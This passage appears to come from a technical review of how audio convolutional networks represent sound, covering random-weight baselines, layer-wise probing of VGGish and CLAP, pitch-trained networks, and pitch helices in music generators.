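Pons and Serra tested nine main designs. Three took the waveform as input: a stack of seven blocks with filters 3 samples long, a network whose first filters cover 512 samples, and a variant with five filter lengths from 32 to 512 samples. The other six took a mel spectrogram with 96 bands. One, VGG, is a computer-vision design that stacks 3 × 3 filters. The other five have a single layer with larger filters, some tall enough to cover most of the frequency bands (for timbre) and some long in time (for rhythm).

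For each clip, they averaged each channel and joined the averages from all layers into one list of about 120 or 3,500 numbers, depending on how many channels the network had. They trained two kinds of classifier on these lists, a support vector machine and an extreme learning machine, which is itself a layer of random weights followed by a least-squares fit. For comparison, they used 120 numbers based on MFCCs, long-established hand-crafted coefficients that summarise the broad shape of the spectrum.

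| Task | Even guessing | MFCCs | Best random network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 music genres (GTZAN) | 10% | 53.4% | 59.7% (VGG) | 82.1% |
| 13 rhythm classes (Extended Ballroom) | 7.7% | 63.3% | 89.8% (temporal filters) | 93.7% |
| 10 city sounds (Urban Sound 8K) | 10% | 65.5% | 70.7% (VGG) | 73% |

The best random networks closed about 69% of the gap between guessing and the trained network on genre, and about 95% on the other two tasks. These comparisons are rough because the trained results come from other papers with different designs, and the genre network was also trained on the much larger Million Song Dataset. The trained city-sound network reached 79% when its training data included altered copies of the recordings. The best random-network results all used about 3,500 features, which gave them an advantage over the MFCCs.

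The rhythm result shows how much knowledge an architecture can contain, even when its weights are random. The best-performing design first averages the spectrogram over frequency, which discards most of the information about pitch and timbre and leaves a curve of energy over time. Its longest filters then cover 165 frames, or about 3.5 seconds, enough for several beats of dance music. Adding filters for timbre made the result worse. Much of the performance comes from the designer's knowledge that tempo shows up in the energy curve.

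The number of frequency bands each filter spans, a smaller design choice, had a similar effect. Filters spanning all 96 bands can slide only in time, while filters spanning 86 can also slide in frequency. Taking the maximum over those positions keeps the response nearly the same when a spectral pattern moves to a higher or lower pitch. The 86-band filters did better in most comparisons, and earlier work had found the same with trained networks.

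Random baselines can also give misleading scores. When Pons and Serra reproduced an earlier experiment, they found that the score depended on how they grouped the songs into batches. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the statistics of the clips in each batch. Scores were highest when each batch contained songs of only one genre, because the rescaling then gave those songs a shared cue. Pons and Serra removed batch normalisation for their main experiments.

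### Orchestral music before and after training

In *A Methodology for Exploring Deep Convolutional Features in Relation to Hand-Crafted Features*, Yanchenko, Soltani and colleagues (2021) trained their own networks for comparison, which Pons and Serra did not do. They used five small designs, each with three convolutional layers, and the input was a mel spectrogram of four seconds of sound. The three datasets were 50,000 single notes from eight instrument families; 19,667 clips of orchestral works by five composers, all performed by the Berlin Philharmonic under Karajan; and 52,999 clips of Beethoven's symphonies played by ten orchestras.

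A linear classifier was trained on each layer. With the basic design, the trained last layer gave 96.4% accuracy on instrument family, 72.4% on composer and 82.3% on orchestra. Guessing gave 26.5%, 25.2% and 10.4%, and four hand-crafted features combined gave 84.1%, 64.0% and 73.3%. In untrained copies of two of the designs, tested on instruments and composers, every layer scored well above guessing. Training improved accuracy only in the later layers.

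They also trained separate networks to recognise instrument family, pitch and loudness, then used each network's features for all three tasks. The training task made almost no difference, so finding pitch information in the instrument network would not show that learning to recognise instruments had produced it. The pitch information was also crude. A linear readout of the instrument network's last layer had a typical error of 9.5 semitones, compared with 21 for always predicting the average pitch and 11.6 for the hand-crafted features.

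### How similar are two sets of features?

Yanchenko and colleagues then measured how closely each layer resembled the hand-crafted features. These included average power, the time each frequency band took to fade to −70 dB, and summaries of a wavelet transform. Their measure, linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), starts with a table X that has one row per sound and one column per network feature, and a similar table Y for the hand-crafted features. After subtracting each column's mean, it computes

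CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every network feature and every hand-crafted one, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. With one feature on each side, CKA is simply their squared correlation. Reordering the channels does not change it, but features that vary a lot count for more than features that vary little.

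Early layers closely resembled the hand-crafted features both before and after training. In the last layer, untrained features resembled the hand-crafted ones more than trained features did on all three datasets. Much of this similarity is unsurprising, because a wavelet feature is itself a convolution with a fixed filter.

The last layer may still contain the hand-crafted features even though its similarity to them drops after training. Suppose a layer has one channel that follows a descriptor perfectly, so that its CKA with the descriptor is 1. If training adds 99 unrelated channels that vary equally strongly, CKA falls to 0.1, although the first channel still follows the descriptor perfectly. A more direct test is to give the classifier both the trained and the hand-crafted features. On the orchestra task, adding average power to the trained features changed almost nothing (82.3% to 82.4%),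 while adding all four hand-crafted features raised accuracy to 84.2%. The trained layer therefore already provided most, but not quite all, of what the hand-crafted features could contribute.

### Sixteen coin-flip filters

Saxe and colleagues attribute the success of random weights to two properties of certain networks that combine convolution with pooling. Even before training, these networks respond more to some frequencies than to others, and they respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever it occurs in the input.

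Filters with four weights are enough to show both properties. Suppose a coin toss sets each weight to 1 or −1, giving 16 possible filters, and the sound is sampled at 8,000 Hz. The filter (1, 1, 1, −1) multiplies the power of a 1,000 Hz tone by 6.83 and that of a 3,000 Hz tone by 1.17. The filter (1, 1, −1, 1) swaps these two factors. Eight of the 16 filters act like the first and eight like the second, so any set of tosses gives a filter that separates the two tones.

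The filter's output still oscillates around zero. Replacing negative values with zero and averaging over time turns it into a steady number, about 0.8 for the favoured tone and 0.3 for the other if both have an amplitude of 1. This number hardly depends on when the tone starts. A classifier that has one filter of each kind can subtract one filter's number from the other's and identify the tone at any loudness.

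Longer filters, whether random or learned, can separate closer tones. Pons and Serra's 512-sample filters can separate tones as little as about 23 Hz apart. At that spacing, about half of all such filters with normally distributed random weights pass one tone with more than three times the power of the other. A classifier can use this uneven response, although Haider and colleagues treated it as an obstacle to training.

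The same filters can also look like brightness detectors. If the share of the higher tone in a mix of the two gradually increases while total power stays fixed, the spectral centroid rises linearly from 1,000 to 3,000 Hz. The output power of (1, 1, −1, 1) also rises linearly, from 1.17 to 6.83 times the input power, so the correlation between them is exactly 1. This filter's four weights were chosen by coin toss, but a researcher who found the same unit in a trained network might well report that the network had learned brightness.

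A feature's resemblance to a known acoustic descriptor is weak evidence that the network learned it. Sound has a lot of structure, so almost any set of filters will produce outputs that follow some of it.

### Comparisons with the brain

Neuroscientists have also tested how well untrained audio networks predict brain activity. They play the same sounds to a network and to people in an fMRI scanner, then fit a linear regression that predicts the activity at each point in the brain from the network's activations. The regression works like a linear probe, except that it predicts a brain response instead of a pitch label.

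In *Inductive biases, pretraining and fine-tuning jointly account for brain responses to speech*, Millet and King (2021) used brain recordings from 102 Dutch speakers listening to sentences. Their networks had three convolutional layers followed by a recurrent one. Versions with random weights predicted brain responses better than mel filter banks alone. Training on Dutch speech improved the predictions in every layer except the first, which agrees with the orchestral results.

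Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, got a less favourable result for random weights. They tested how well 19 networks, including convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers, predicted brain responses to 165 everyday sounds. As a control, they shuffled the trained weights within each stage of a network, which keeps the architecture and the overall distribution of weights but destroys the structure learned in training. Every shuffled network predicted the responses worse than its trained version, and none beat a standard bank of hand-designed filters.

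The two studies probably disagree less than they seem to. Millet and King's baseline contained only the energy in each frequency band, while Tuckute and colleagues' baseline also had filters for how the spectrum varies across frequency and time. Random convolutions may improve on a plain spectrum but still do worse than filters designed by experts. The studies also used different sounds and different ways of removing what a network had learned.

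Tuckute and colleagues also split the brain responses into six components. Shuffling the network's weights reduced prediction accuracy much less for the two components that reflect tuning to low and high frequencies. The researchers suggest that a convolutional network fed with a model of the inner ear makes frequency explicit whatever its weights are. Training mattered most for the components that respond selectively to pitch, speech and music. An untrained network may therefore be a harder baseline to beat for claims about frequency than for claims about pitch.

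More recent work has followed networks during training. In *Better audio representations are more brain-like*, Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2025) tracked the transformer EnCodecMAE and found that its similarity to brain responses rose during training, faster in the last layers than in the first. *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning* (2025) reports that self-supervised audio models need pretraining to detect regular patterns in sequences of sounds. Pretraining on speech alone was not enough, and models learned to detect the patterns faster from music than from environmental sounds.

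### Units that respond to music

Music selectivity is the clearest example of a property that architecture does not supply. In *Spontaneous emergence of rudimentary music detectors in deep neural networks*, Kim, Kim and Jeong (2024) trained convolutional networks to detect everyday sounds after removing all the music they could find from the training data. They then picked out the 12.5% of units in one late layer that responded most selectively to music. On a separate set of 165 sounds, these units responded 1.88 times as strongly to music as to other sounds. The ratio was 1.61 in networks trained with music and only 1.03 in random networks.

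The selective units also responded less when Kim and colleagues cut music into 50-millisecond pieces and rearranged them, which destroys its longer patterns. Units chosen in the same way from random networks, or from networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels, did not show this effect. Training alone was therefore not enough, and the networks had to learn something that carried over to new sounds.

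Kim and colleagues found it much easier to classify sounds as music than to find units selective for music. A linear classifier separated music from other sounds with an average precision of 0.887 using the trained network's features and 0.828 using a fixed bank of hand-designed filters, compared with a chance level of 0.266. From these scores alone, training would seem to add little.

### Available is not the same as used

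Silencing channels in an untrained network cannot show whether the network uses them, because no later layer has learned to rely on them. Kim and colleagues could run this test because their networks had been trained to detect sounds. Silencing the music-selective units impaired sound detection more than silencing the same number of less selective units. The networks were evidently using the music-selective units to detect sounds other than music.

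The opposite mistake is to dismiss a feature because an untrained copy of the network has it too. In the orchestral networks, training did not make the early layers any better for classification, yet the accurate last layer received all its input through them. If a layer scores the same before and after training, then training did not make the property easier to read at that layer, but later layers may still depend on it. According to Pons and Serra, Rosenfeld and Tsotsos showed that this can happen in image networks by fixing most of a network's weights at random values and training only a small portion. Accuracy fell only slightly.

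## From note names to genres in the layers of VGGish, CLAP and MobileNetV3

In the orchestral networks, training improved only the later layers. Several groups have tried to find out what the later layers of such classifiers contain that the earlier ones do not. The first studies relied on listening and on comparisons with familiar acoustic measurements. Later studies tested layers one by one on tasks ranging from naming a note to naming a genre.

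### Listening to a genre classifier

Choi, Fazekas and Sandler (2016), in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification*, trained a network with five convolutional layers to sort songs into ballad, dance and hip-hop, which it did with 75% accuracy. To hear what a feature responded to, they used a procedure they call auralisation, which, like Yadav's sonification, sends one feature's activations backwards through the network. Here the result is a spectrogram without phase, so they added the original recording's phase to convert it to sound.

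Most first-layer features detected onsets. They responded to vertical lines in the spectrogram, which appear when many frequencies start at once, as in a drum hit. One second-layer feature picked out bass notes, and one third-layer feature isolated the kick drum. Fourth-layer features were harder to name, and Choi and colleagues could give only loose labels to those in the fifth layer, such as "harmo-rhythmic texture".

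The features seem to become more abstract with depth, but the filters also cover more time and a wider range of frequencies. Every layer has 3 × 3 filters, and pooling shrinks the grid between layers. A filter therefore covers 93 milliseconds by 86 Hz in the first layer and 1,137 milliseconds by 1,270 Hz in the fifth. A first-layer filter can't respond to a rhythm, however it is trained, because 93 milliseconds is too short to contain one.

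Auralisation shows which parts of one recording activated a feature, but not whether the feature behaves the same way on other recordings or whether the classifier relies on it. One fifth-layer feature stayed silent on the only hip-hop track among four excerpts, and Choi and colleagues suggest it may help to recognise hip-hop. With only one such track, the singer or the tempo could explain the silence just as well.

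In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues synthesised 224 signals that varied in instrument, chord and key, then correlated the features' responses to pairs of signals that differed in only one of these. Changing the key affected the responses least throughout the network. Changing the instrument had the largest effect in the first layer, but by the fifth layer all three changes had similarly small effects. Pooling probably accounts for some of this robustness, since it discards small shifts in time and frequency. They did not test an untrained network, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the robustness was learned.

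### Matching activations to known descriptors

In *A Case Study of Deep-Learned Activations via Hand-Crafted Audio Features*, Slizovskaia, Gómez and Haro (2018) used computed descriptors instead of a listener. They examined three networks, including VGGish, a convolutional network from Google trained to label YouTube videos. For the early layers, they separated each spectrogram into harmonic and percussive parts, roughly its sustained tones and short bursts, and compared the activation maps with each part. Pooling and padding shrink and shift the maps, so the comparison used SIFT, an image-matching method that tolerates both changes.

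Some maps in VGGish's first layer resembled the separated spectrograms, but the second layer had no strong matches. Results for another network were inconsistent, possibly because SIFT produced false matches. Slizovskaia and colleagues planned to compare the maps with chromagrams, which add up the energy in each of the 12 pitch classes, but the paper gives no results for that comparison.

For the later layers, they correlated single units with loudness and with onset rate, the number of note or drum onsets per second. One of the 4,096 units in VGGish's first fully connected layer correlated with loudness at 0.76. This is very unlikely to be luck, since the largest of 4,096 chance correlations across 500 recordings would be about 0.17. But a louder recording raises every value in the input spectrogram, so even an untrained network might well contain such a unit. The correlation also does not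 show that VGGish uses the unit to recognise anything.

### Six tasks at seven depths

Gautam, Tapaswi and Alluri (*Localizing Auditory Concepts in CNNs*, 2024) instead asked which layers of a network are best for tasks of increasing complexity. They began with CLAP, which has an audio encoder and a text encoder. Training on 128,000 pairs of sounds and captions brings each sound's vector close to its caption's vector (*CLAP*, 2022). Gautam and colleagues later added VGGish and MobileNetV3, a compact design from image recognition.

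The three researchers chose three music tasks and three speech tasks and ranked the tasks in each set from low to high level, according to their summary in *ICMPC 2025*, IIIT Hyderabad's report on a music-perception conference.

| Level | Music task | Classes, clips | Speech task | Classes, clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Note name (NSynth) | 12, 1,800 | Consonant (PCVC) | 23, 1,794 |
| Middle | Instrument (Medley-solos-DB) | 7, 965 | Keyword (Speech Commands) | 35, 1,750 |
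| High | Genre (GTZAN) | 10, 1,000 | Number of speakers (LibriCount) | 11, 1,100 |

They recorded activations at six equally spaced convolutional blocks and at the first fully connected layer. They then classified each sound with k-nearest neighbours, which assigns the most common label among the k labelled sounds with the closest activations. They scored the classifier by five-fold cross-validation, so each clip was tested once.

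The abstract of Gautam's thesis, *Investigating Auditory Concepts in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), attributes the results on the six tasks to linear probes, but the figure captions refer to k-nearest neighbours and the effect of changing k. The conference summary also describes k-nearest neighbours, so the layer curves were almost certainly produced with that method. The thesis does use trained probes in a separate experiment, which looks for instruments inside a transformer trained to classify genre.

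In CLAP, accuracy on note names was 47% at the first layer and below 30% at later ones. Genre accuracy was below 66% until the last layer, where it reached 75%. Instrument recognition rose from 55% at the third layer to 71% at the fourth and 97% at the last. The same trends appeared in VGGish and MobileNetV3 and in the speech tasks, where speaker count depended on deep layers. With this many clips, sampling error is only one or two percentage points, which is too small to explain these differences.

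The instrument result does not fit the hierarchy neatly. In CLAP, instrument accuracy peaked at the last layer, as genre accuracy did, whereas a middle-level task should peak in the middle layers. The researchers point instead to the jump in instrument accuracy at the fourth layer. *Layer-wise Investigation of Large-Scale Self-Supervised Music Representation Models* (2025) found that the music models MusicFM and MuQ classified instruments and detected singers better in their lower layers and classified genre better in their higher ones. The depth at which a network best separates instruments evidently depends on the network and its training as well as on the task.

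### What nearest neighbours can miss

A nearest-neighbour classifier cannot learn to ignore irrelevant channels. Suppose one channel differs by 1 between two notes, while 100 other channels vary independently with the instrument, each with a standard deviation of 1. The instrument channels would contribute about 200 to the squared distance between two sounds, with a standard deviation of about 28, while a change of note would add only 1. The nearest neighbour would therefore have the right note barely more often than chance, whereas a linear probe could use only the relevant channel and classify every note correctly.

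The fall from 47% to below 30% therefore means that notes account for less of the distance between sounds in CLAP's later layers. Those layers may still encode the notes in a form a linear probe could extract.

A note name covers every octave, so a low C and a high C count as the same class. The classifier can score well by finding neighbours at exactly the same pitch, so the early peak doesn't show that the layer groups octaves together.

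The 97% for instruments may also be too high. Medley-solos-DB contains short excerpts from longer recordings, and balancing the folds by class does not keep excerpts from the same recording in the same fold, so the nearest neighbour of a violin clip could be another excerpt of the same violinist in the same room.

Gautam found that changing k had no major effect on the trend across layers in any model or dataset. Cutting every clip to one second also left the general trends in place, although accuracy on the high-level tasks levelled off at an earlier layer. The advantage of deep layers on genre therefore does not depend on long clips.

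### Clusters of units in CLAP

In the 2024 workshop paper, Gautam and colleagues also looked inside single layers. They developed an automated method, which needs only a few thousand sounds, that traces a class in a dataset to a cluster of units and scores how much the cluster contributes to distinguishing that class from others. This gives evidence of where in a layer the information is, which the layer's overall accuracy doesn't show.

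The reported finding is about how well CLAP's activations distinguish classes. It doesn't show whether changing a violin cluster, for example, would affect CLAP's output. This would be convenient to test because CLAP's text encoder supplies a ready-made classifier. A researcher could replace the cluster's activations with their averages and check whether the embeddings of violin recordings move away from the caption "a violin" while those of flute recordings stay near theirs. Random clusters of the same size would serve as the control, and the test sounds should be different from the ones used to select the cluster.

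Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, ran a test of this kind on a self-supervised transformer. Silencing neurons they had identified as specific to certain classes changed genre accuracy more than silencing random neurons. Gautam's thesis also includes a separate transformer experiment in which adding or subtracting an instrument's direction changed the predicted genre. Neither result shows that the clusters in CLAP's convolutional encoder have the same role.

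### A hierarchy like human hearing?

Gautam and colleagues take the layer curves as strong evidence that convolutional networks learn a hierarchy of sound, and compare it to the one in the human brain. The comparison draws on Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018), who trained a network to recognise speech and music and used it to predict fMRI responses. The layers that best predicted responses in the primary auditory cortex differed from those that best predicted responses in the areas beyond it. In other recordings, however, every auditory region most resembled the same layer, the first fully connected one.

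The six-task experiments involved no brain recordings or listeners, so they can show only that the order of tasks in the network agrees with a theory of hearing. That order might have a simpler cause. Deeper layers have larger receptive fields and coarser grids, and both favor genre over notes. The layers of VGGish show how large these differences are. The grid sizes below come from *Composing General Audio Representation by Fusing Multilayer Features of a Pre-trained Model* (Niizumi, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2022), and the receptive fields follow from the filter and pooling sizes.

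| VGGish layer | Channels | Grid (time × frequency) | Receptive field (frames × mel bands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 64 | 96 × 64 | 3 × 3 |
| Convolution 2 | 128 | 48 × 32 | 8 × 8 |
| Convolution 3 | 256 | 24 × 16 | 18 × 18 |
| Convolution 4 | 256 | 24 × 16 | 26 × 26 |
| Convolution 5 | 512 | 12 × 8 | 46 × 46 |
| Convolution 6 | 512 | 12 × 8 | 62 × 62 |
| First fully connected | 4,096 | – | 96 × 64 |

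VGGish takes 96 frames as input, just under a second of audio. Identifying a note requires the exact positions of its harmonics. The first convolution keeps these to within one mel band, but by the sixth, neighbouring positions are eight bands apart. Genre depends more on rhythm and instrumentation, which the first convolution's three-frame filters cannot capture.

The network could still keep information about notes after pooling. The number of channels grows as the frequency axis shrinks, so each time step has 4,096 values in each of the six convolutional layers. Different channels could represent different pitches, but the network would have to learn this in training, and the task of labelling videos does little to encourage it.

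The one-second check does not rule out this explanation, because the layers still have very different receptive fields within one second. The explanation also predicts the earlier levelling-off. *Transformation of audio embeddings into interpretable, concept-based representations* (2025) notes that the convolutional versions of CLAP use an encoder called CNN14. A value in CNN14's last block can draw on 284 frames, or roughly two to three seconds, so the deepest layers gain no further context from a one-second clip.

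Gautam's results for the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST) help separate the two explanations. Attention lets every layer of AST draw on the whole clip, and the grid does not shrink from layer to layer. Accuracy on note names still peaked in the earliest layers and then fell, so pooling cannot be the only reason it falls with depth. Accuracy on speaker count was about the same at every layer, which suggests that deep layers in the convolutional networks counted speakers better largely because they drew on more of the clip. The comparison is imperfect because AST also differs from those networks in other ways.

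Niizumi and colleagues also found part of this pattern, using a different classifier. They trained linear classifiers on the layers of VGGish and CNN14, pooling features only over time to preserve frequency positions. Accuracy peaked in late layers for genre and environmental sounds, and in middle layers for pitch and instrument family. Combining features from a middle layer of CNN14 with those from its last layer raised pitch accuracy from 10.4% to 32.4% but lowered genre accuracy from 79.7% to 77.4%. They suggest that pitch is easier to detect in earlier layers because those layers have finer frequency resolution.

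Speaker identity is harder to reconcile with a progression from simple to abstract features across layers. Recognising a person by voice seems at least as abstract as recognising a genre, yet speaker identification also peaked in the middle layers, and the same addition to CNN14 raised its score from 8.0% to 50.6%. Voices differ in pitch and other fine spectral detail, so resolution explains this result better than abstraction does. Deep layers may not hold abstract concepts even where they perform best. *AND*, which uses language models to describe what audio neurons respond to, found that networks tell sounds apart by combining basic acoustic features. The last layer also doesn't reliably perform best. *Listening at the Right Layer* reports that relying on it lowers scores by at least 10 points in about half of the combinations of encoder and task.

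The most useful control would be to run the six tasks on several untrained copies of each network. If the architecture produces the curves, the untrained copies should also get worse at notes and better at genre with depth, whereas if training produces them, this crossover should be absent. The architecture may well contribute substantially, since Pons and Serra's untrained networks recognised genres well above chance, although with all their layers combined.

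Training the same architecture to name notes would show whether pooling forces note information out of the deep layers or whether training on video labels and captions merely does not reward keeping it. Untrained copies could not distinguish these explanations. If the deep layers of the note-trained network identified notes well, pooling could not be what removes this information from VGGish or CLAP. The training task had only a small effect in Yanchenko and colleagues' networks, which points towards the architecture, but those networks had only three convolutional layers.

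## How pitch is represented in pitch-trained networks and music generators

VGGish and CLAP may lose note information in their deep layers because pooling blurs frequency, or because their training does not reward keeping it. Networks trained only on pitch help to separate these explanations. In *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics*, Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott (2021) trained convolutional networks to identify the fundamental frequency of short sounds. Their networks also pool activations between layers, yet the median error was well below 1%, or less than a fifth of a semitone. Pooling therefore does not have to remove pitch from deep layers. The comparison is loose, because Saddler and colleagues selected their architectures for this task and gave them input with much finer timing than a mel spectrogram.

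### Training on a simulated ear

The training set had 2.1 million clips of speech and single instrument notes, each 50 milliseconds long. Saddler and colleagues chose clips with a regular repetition rate and mixed them with background noise from YouTube recordings, at levels from 10 decibels quieter than the clip to 10 decibels louder. The networks chose among 700 fundamental frequencies between 80 and 1,000 Hz, spaced a sixteenth of a semitone apart. Recorded instrument notes are about a semitone apart, so the researchers shifted the pitch of each one by a random amount of up to 3% to fill the gaps.

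The input came from a fixed model of the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates frequencies. The model turned each clip into the firing rates of 100 auditory nerve fibres at 1,000 time steps. Each fibre responds best to one frequency, and its firing also rises and falls in step with the sound wave (phase locking), up to about 3,000 Hz in this model. A 220 Hz note therefore affects both which fibres are active and when they fire.

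Saddler and colleagues trained 400 networks with randomly generated architectures, which had one to eight convolutional layers and varied in filter shape and pooling. They then studied the ten most accurate. Wrong answers were mostly neighbouring frequencies or frequencies a whole number of octaves away, and people make the same mistakes when matching pitches.

### Listening tests for networks

Most listeners hear a pitch of 220 Hz in a sound with components at 440, 660 and 880 Hz, although it has no energy at 220 Hz. This effect, called the missing fundamental, is useful for distinguishing a detector for a pitch of 220 Hz from a detector for energy at 220 Hz, because only the pitch detector would respond to this sound.

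To measure how finely a network distinguishes pitches, Saddler and colleagues gave it 121 tones within 6% of a reference frequency and compared its answers for all 7,260 pairs. They defined the threshold as the difference in fundamental frequency at which the network ranks 70.7% of pairs correctly. They repeated the test with tones whose lowest audible harmonic was the second, the third and so on. Thresholds stayed below 1% when the lowest harmonic was the second through the fifth, so the networks did not need the fundamental. Above the fifth, thresholds rose steeply. Human thresholds also rise, but at a somewhat higher harmonic.

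This test would miss octave errors because it limited the network's answers to a one-octave range around the reference. The other four tests changed the tones in different ways.

| Change to the tone | Response of people and networks |
|---|---|
| Odd and even harmonics start at different points in their cycles, which doubles the number of peaks in the sound's envelope | Pitch doubles, but only if the harmonics are high-numbered |
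| All components move up by the same number of hertz | Pitch rises in proportion, but only if the harmonics are low-numbered |
| One low harmonic is a few percent out of tune | Pitch shifts slightly, and less in the networks than in people |
| A high-frequency tone carries the timing pattern of a low one | Discrimination is worse than for an ordinary low tone |

The training set included none of these tones, and the researchers did not fit the networks to human results. Across all 400 networks, those that were better at the training task also behaved more like people in every test but the last. Even networks that did poorly at the training task passed the last test, so passing it is weak evidence of human-like hearing. Saddler and colleagues suspect that the high-frequency tones produce nerve activity that natural sounds rarely cause, so almost any network trained on natural sounds would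 handle them badly.

### Changing the ear and the sounds

People and networks discriminate pitch best from low-numbered harmonics. The traditional explanation is that the filters in the cochlea are too wide to separate high-numbered harmonics. Another possibility is that speech and music have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a listener gets more practice with low harmonics. Both conditions held for all 400 networks, so comparing the networks could not show which condition mattered. Saddler and colleagues therefore changed one condition at a time and retrained the ten best architectures from new random weights.

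| Changed condition | Result after retraining |
|---|---|
| Phase locking limited to 1,000 Hz or less | Worse thresholds even with all harmonics present |
| Phase locking extended to 6,000 or 9,000 Hz | Little change |
| Cochlear filters half as wide | Best threshold 0.27%, compared with 0.32% |
| Cochlear filters twice as wide | No significant change in the best threshold |
| Waveform input and 100 learned filters instead of the cochlea | Little ability to get pitch from high-numbered harmonics |
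| Speech and music with the low frequencies weakened | Much weaker advantage for low-numbered harmonics |
| Synthetic tones with the spectral statistics of speech and music | Human-like advantage for low-numbered harmonics |
| Synthetic tones with the average spectrum inverted | Advantage reversed (correlation with human thresholds −0.98) |
| No background noise | Poor thresholds when the lowest harmonic is above the second |

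In these networks, the advantage of low harmonics comes mainly from the training sounds, not from filter width as the traditional explanation holds. Thresholds began to rise at around the sixth harmonic whether the filters were narrow, normal or wide. But inverting the average spectrum of the training tones made the networks good with high-numbered harmonics and poor with low-numbered ones.

A network's ability to identify pitch when the fundamental is missing depends on noise in its training data. Noise can mask any harmonic, so a network that relied on the fundamental alone would often fail on a noisy training set. Without noise, the fundamental is always audible, and networks trained this way seem to have relied mostly on it. They still discriminated pure tones to within 1%, but they struggled when the lowest harmonics were missing.

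Inspecting one trained network could not have led to these conclusions. Suppose a researcher found units in it that respond to a pitch of 220 Hz whether or not the sound has energy at 220 Hz. Ablating them could show that the network uses them, but not why they emerged, because the cochlea, the sounds, the noise and the architecture were all present throughout training and any of them might be responsible. Retraining with only one of these changed lets the researcher attribute a difference in the outcome to that change. Repeating this with ten architectures makes it unlikely that the difference is an accident of one network.

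One weakness is that the ten architectures were selected for performing well under normal conditions, which may put them at a disadvantage under altered ones. Saddler and colleagues addressed this for the most severe loss of phase locking, a limit of 50 Hz. They supplied ten times as many nerve fibres and swapped the time and frequency axes, so that filters that had been long in time now spanned many fibres. Thresholds improved modestly but stayed abnormal. Unsuitable architectures also cannot easily explain the results of the networks trained on inverted spectra, since those networks did well where normal networks did badly.

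### Do people need the same timing?

Saddler and colleagues also tested which cues the normally trained networks use, without retraining them. They rescaled each nerve fibre's activity so that all fibres had the same average over time, which removes the pattern of strong and weak activity along the cochlea but keeps the timing of the firing. The rescaling had almost no effect on the networks' behaviour. Together with the retraining results, this suggests that the networks get pitch mainly from timing.

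Researchers dispute whether people do the same. Oxenham (2023) points out in *Questions and controversies surrounding the perception and neural coding of pitch* that hearing loss can widen the cochlear filters, which does impair human pitch perception. The networks may be less sensitive to filter width because they have access to all the timing information in the simulated nerve, which the brain may not be able to extract. Oxenham also notes that the tests covered fundamentals of only about 100 to 300 Hz, less than two of the more than seven octaves of musical pitch. Guest and Oxenham (2022) report in *Human discrimination and modeling of high-frequency complex tones* that people can perceive pitch accurately even when all the separable harmonics lie above the presumed limit of phase locking.

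The importance of timing also depends on the task. Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, applied the same retraining method to speech. Lowering the phase-locking limit from 3,000 to 50 Hz reduced voice recognition accuracy by 10.5 percentage points, but word recognition accuracy by only 2.1. A finding about how one network represents sound may therefore not apply to a network trained for another task, even if both receive the same input.

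### Units tuned to pitch

Saddler and colleagues also measured the responses of individual units in the best pitch network. A unit tuned to a frequency of 414 Hz should respond to any note with a harmonic at that frequency, whereas a unit tuned to a pitch of 414 Hz should respond only to notes with a fundamental frequency of 414 Hz, whichever harmonics are present. To distinguish these, they plotted each unit's response against fundamental frequency for pure tones and for four kinds of complex tone, with harmonics 1–9, 2–10, 4–12 or 6–14. They scored each unit by the average correlation between its pure-tone curve and its four complex-tone curves.

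Units in the first layer were tuned to frequency, those in the middle layers had complicated responses, and those in the last layer were tuned to pitch. Average scores rose with depth in all ten networks. The rise disappeared when the researchers randomly shifted the components of the complex tones so they were no longer harmonics of one fundamental, so the deeper units respond to harmonic structure and not just to the spacing between components.

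This is much stronger evidence of pitch tuning than a correlation between a unit and pitch across ordinary recordings, because the pitch stays the same while the spectrum changes greatly. The result is less impressive in the last layer, which has one unit for each of the 700 possible answers, because training directly rewarded each unit for responding to its own fundamental. The gradual rise in the earlier layers is more informative, because no label specified what those units should represent. Running the same tones through untrained copies would show how much of that rise is due to training. The researchers did not record from single units again in the retrained networks, so the retraining results explain how the behaviour emerges but not how single units get their tuning.

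### Notes on a helix

Musical pitch ranges from low to high, and note names repeat every octave, so 220 Hz and 440 Hz are both an A. Psychologists often draw pitch as a helix, in which height shows how high a note is and the angle around the axis shows its name, so notes an octave apart lie directly above one another.

Yagi, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Music Foundation Models Embed Pitch in Helical Structure?*, looked for a pitch helix in two music generators, OpenAI's Jukebox and Meta's MusicGen. Each has a convolutional codec that turns sound into discrete codes and a transformer that learns to predict the next code. They recorded activations from the transformers, so their results are only indirect evidence about convolutional encoders.

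The researchers used 92 synthesised instruments from the dataset that accompanies *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?*. For each one, they ran 36 notes through the model, covering every semitone from C3 to B5, and averaged each layer's activations over time. This gives 36 points per layer, in 4,800 dimensions for Jukebox and 2,048 for MusicGen. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most, reduced these to five dimensions. Yagi and colleagues then tried all ten ways of choosing three of the five and fitted a helix to each:

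y(p) = h(p)·c + r(p)·(cos θ(p)·u + sin θ(p)·v)

h(p) = h₁·p + h₀,  r(p) = r₁·p + r₀,  θ(p) = ω·(p − p₀)

Here p counts semitones from 1 to 36, c is the direction of the axis, and u and v span the plane of the circle. The height h and the angle θ change steadily with pitch. The radius r may grow or shrink, so the helix can be conical. The helix makes one turn per octave when ω = π/6.

The fit score, Helicality, is the inverse of the mean squared distance between the recorded points x and the helix:

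Helicality = 1 / ( (1/36) · Σ |x(p) − y(p)|² )

An instrument's score is its highest Helicality in any layer. Across the 92 instruments, the average score was 2.28 for Jukebox and 1.16 for MusicGen. In Jukebox, the scores ranged from 0.812 for the ocarina to 9.410 for the Hammond organ. Random points scored 0.371, and Yagi and colleagues count any higher score as a helix.
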